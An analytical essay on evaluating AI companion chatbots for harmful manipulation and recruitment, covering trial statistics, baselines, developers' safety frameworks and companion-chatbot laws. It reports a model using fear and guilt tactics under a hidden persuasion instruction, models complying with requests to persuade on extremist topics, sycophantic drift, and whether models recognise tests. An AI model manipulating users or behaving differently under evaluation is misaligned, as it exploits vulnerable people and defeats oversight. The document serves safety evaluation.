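Counting manipulative replies can't replace the trial. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India consider a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. One version of the instruction also told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. Under that version, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3%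 of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% under the other version. Yet the researchers often found no significant difference between the two versions in what people came to believe or do. The model also used more of these tactics with simulated people than with real ones, so tests with simulated users may overstate the rate in ordinary use.

The table lists some patterns an evaluator might find.

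| Pattern | Conclusion it permits | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits well when told to, never starts on its own | An operator could misuse it, but ordinary use looks safer | Whether drift appears in longer conversations |
| Recruits badly when told to, but agrees with whatever the user believes | It is a poor tool for a movement and still a risk for drift | How often users bring it such ideas |
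| Strong bonds, no change in belief | People grew fond of it, but it did not convert them to this cause in this time | Whether they would do what it asks |
| Beliefs change, nobody acts | It persuades people but has not recruited them | Whether the request was too demanding |
| People act, beliefs stay the same | They may be doing the chatbot a favour | Whether they continue once it is gone |
| Relational and task-focused versions recruit equally well | There is no sign that the friendship matters | Whether the trial was large enough to tell |
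| Clean tests, worrying logs | The tests missed something, or the logs contain false alarms | A sample of flagged conversations, and whether the model recognised the tests |
| Bad tests, clean logs | The model can do harm that nobody has yet seen it do | Whether the monitor would have caught it |

People are likely to read too much into a result that shows strong bonds but no change in belief. In research on human recruiters, a bond sometimes came long before belief and sometimes never led to it, so the result would not support a critic who called the bond the first stage of recruitment or a company that called the unchanged beliefs proof of safety.

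### When nobody in the study is recruited

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 people a companion for 14 weeks and it recruits none of them. The true rate could still be above zero. If each person has a probability p of becoming a recruit, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1,000, or 0.3%

If the true rate were any higher, a trial of this size would find at least one recruit more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of participants closely approximates this upper limit for any fairly large study that finds no cases.

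Among a billion users, 0.3% is three million people. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, since the trial would probably give the same result if the true rate were one in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million participants, so no feasible trial can rule out harm at that rate.

The trial studied people who talked to a friendly chatbot most days, so its 0.3% bound applies only to similar users. A billion is therefore also too large a number to multiply by if most users only want help with tasks such as drafting emails. In the Pew survey, 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship, or about 8% of those who used chatbots at all. If that 8% held worldwide, a billion users would include 80 million companion users, and 0.3% of them is 240,000 people.

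The bound holds only if the participants resemble the users. Suppose a careful researcher would exclude 1% of companion users, for example because they are having a psychotic episode. The trial then provides no information about them, and in principle the chatbot could recruit every one. The bound for all companion users becomes 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%, more than four times as high. Nobody would expect a chatbot to recruit all of the excluded users, but the evidence for a lower figure has to come from outside the trial.

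Including such people in proportion to their numbers wouldn't help much. About 10 of the 1,000 participants would belong to the susceptible group, and even if none of them were recruited, that result would be compatible with a recruitment rate of up to 26%. A study would need about 300 of them to lower that bound to 1%. Since an ethics board should refuse to let researchers try to recruit 300 people in crisis, the evaluator has to rely on usage data, clinical reports and interviews for this group.

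Results also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US. On health and policy, the model strengthened Indian participants' beliefs less often, yet they were more likely to commit to an action or give up money. A bound from British volunteers may therefore be wrong for Indian users, and surveying only beliefs could mislead researchers about whether it is too high or too low.

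An average can hide a few susceptible people, so the evaluator can also count the people whose views changed a great deal. Suppose that 12 of 1,000 people in the relational group move at least 50 points towards a doctrine on a 100-point scale, compared with 4 of 1,000 in the task-focused group. The extra eight people raise their group's average by only about 0.4 points, which most readers would dismiss. The comparison group is needed because a few people always misread the scale or change their minds for other reasons. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so the result would justify interviewing those 12 people and running a larger study, but not claiming an effect. The evaluator should choose the 50-point cutoff before seeing the data.

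### Choosing the comparison

The same result can look alarming or reassuring depending on the comparison. Suppose researchers invite four groups of people to join the same volunteer project, with these invented results:

| How people heard about the project | Share who joined |
|---|---|
| A public notice, with no personal contact | 4% |
| A task-focused chatbot | 10% |
| A relational chatbot | 12% |
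| A human volunteer who befriended them | 20% |

A journalist could accurately report this result in three ways. The relational chatbot triples recruitment compared with no contact. It adds 2 points compared with the task-focused chatbot, a difference that a trial of ordinary size couldn't distinguish from zero. Compared with the human volunteer, it recruits poorly.

Scale can reverse the last comparison. If the volunteer befriends 10 people over three months, they gain 1.6 recruits beyond the 4% who would have joined anyway, while a relational chatbot with 100,000 users gains 8,000. The volunteer is twice as effective per person, but a movement that wanted the most recruits would choose the chatbot.

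The right baseline depends on the decision. A regulator considering limits on warmth or memory needs to know what those features add, so the right baseline is the task-focused chatbot. A company deciding whether to let a movement run a companion app needs to know what would happen if it refused. The baseline is no contact if the movement would give up, or human volunteers if the movement would send them instead.

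Whether a model appears to add risk depends on what it is compared with. In a study for Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people either talked with a model that was trying to persuade them or read arguments on flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already released.

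A baseline can even make an AI's effect appear negative. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people who talked with the version not instructed to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their views than people who read cards. The researchers suspect the cards were unusually convincing because they presented their arguments as reviews from focus groups.

Companies also have to choose a baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the harm from misuse relative to a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a danger threshold, it may also consider what other companies' models can already do. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding one of many similar models protects few people. But if five companies all reason this way, each can argue that its model adds little to the risk from the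 other four, even though the five together add a great deal.

### What developers check

Google's framework for Google DeepMind's models includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that it would probably cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. Reaching it wouldn't automatically block a release, but Google would have to add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

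The definition refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could include months of companionship, but the framework sets no length for tests. In the study of Gemini 3 Pro, each participant who used the chatbot had one conversation with it, and Google concluded that the model was not near the threshold. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in such studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour, and adds that the company is exploring how to test persuasion ethically on deeply held personal beliefs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, again assesses harmful manipulation and includes independent external testing.

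Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a model that reaches this threshold, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That reasoning is plausible for propaganda, which journalists and opponents can see and answer, but less convincing for an AI companion that talks to each user in private, particularly if the user has few friends left to object.

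A model can stay below Google's threshold and still comply with a recruiter's requests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. The test measured whether the models attempted persuasion, not whether they would have persuaded anyone.

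OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of four risks it tracked before releasing a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to three and left persuasion out. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures could stop an operator who is recruiting people, if OpenAI notices. But under the new framework, no measured level of persuasiveness triggers extra safeguards. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. This addition covers unhealthy bonds with a chatbot, but not how the chatbot might use them.

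In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them because it thought researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Its most relevant work since then is Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Studying real use can reveal drift that a capability test would miss, but only after the model has reached users.

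xAI does test manipulation, but with a word game. One model has up to 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that a model which does badly at such a simple task poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. That would follow if all manipulation drew on the same skill. But a companion doesn't need to outwit anyone to keep a lonely person company for three months, and the other player in the game was a small language model that can't be lonely.

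None of these policies commits a company to a test that lasts longer than one session.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which its chairs and vice-chairs describe as voluntary, gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with part of the AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it and reassess it until it is acceptable. The code's definition of harmful manipulation mentions influence through multi-turn interactions, but a multi-turn conversation can last just ten minutes, and the code doesn't require anything longer. The code also applies to developers of large models, so it usually wouldn't cover a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's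 model.

The AI Act prohibits some manipulative practices, including those that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A trial could provide evidence of likely harm, though the Act doesn't require anyone to run one.

American states have regulated companion chatbots more directly. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person, both at the start and every three hours of continuous use. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires a reminder to take a break every three hours for users the company knows are minors. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, but neither law requires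 companies to test what happens across those interactions.

China's 2026 rules target services that induce emotional dependence. A single conversation could hardly show whether a service does this, so regulators would need evidence from weeks of use to enforce the rules.

### Responding to a bad result

The response should depend on which case produced the bad result. If a model recruits well only when an operator tells it to, limiting the model's memory for all users would be poorly targeted. The company could instead forbid operators to use a companion to recruit users without telling them, and train the model to refuse such instructions. Kowal and colleagues' results show that developers can train models to refuse blatant requests, but not that the same models would refuse a mild instruction to befriend people and mention a meeting in March.

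Checking operators is also more practical than monitoring users, where false alarms would outnumber real cases. A reviewer who reads one app's standing instructions can protect its 100,000 users without opening their conversations. This burdens legitimate organisations, such as the food bank that wants volunteers, but they could still recruit openly. A determined movement could avoid the company by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

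The obvious remedy for drift is to train models to agree less. xAI credits such training for the fall in validated delusions, and OpenAI reported a large improvement on emotional reliance after its October 2025 update. Both results describe what the chatbots wrote, so they don't show whether fewer users were harmed. Some users will also find the retrained models cold.

Limiting memory would make it harder for a chatbot to use a person's grief or loneliness against them. But it might not weaken the bond much, since closeness in the five-day advice trial depended mainly on repeated contact. It would also take away much of what people value in a companion, including practical help such as medication reminders. A narrower rule, which nobody has tested, might let the chatbot keep its memories but stop it from drawing on intimate ones when it asks for money, time or a commitment.

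Reminders that the chatbot is software are easy to add, which may explain why legislators like them. But warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, and many users in love with a companion already know it is a program. The three-hour interval between reminders in New York's rule is also very long. Ines's talks in February ran past an hour, so she would have seen only the notice at the start.

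Prompts to call a friend address isolation more directly. They may fail with the people who need them most, since some heavily dependent Claude users avoided the support Claude recommended. Repeated suggestions to phone home could also harm someone whose family is hostile or violent. The proposed 14-week trial would be a first test of such prompts.

Monitoring doesn't reduce the risk by itself, but it can show whether another measure has worked, especially if the company first introduces that measure for a random share of users. The company would also need to count what users lose, including those who leave for a less careful app.

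Suppose that limiting memory would prevent 300 of the 1,000 extra recruitments in the earlier example of 10 million users. About 33,000 people would lose the feature for every recruitment prevented. That would not be worthwhile if the recruits were only giving up an evening to label animal photographs, but it might be if they were giving away their savings. An evaluator can estimate the numbers, but someone accountable to the public should decide how to weigh them.

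A company that restricts a feature people depend on should announce the change well in advance and let users save their conversations, to reduce the kind of distress that followed Replika's changes in 2023.
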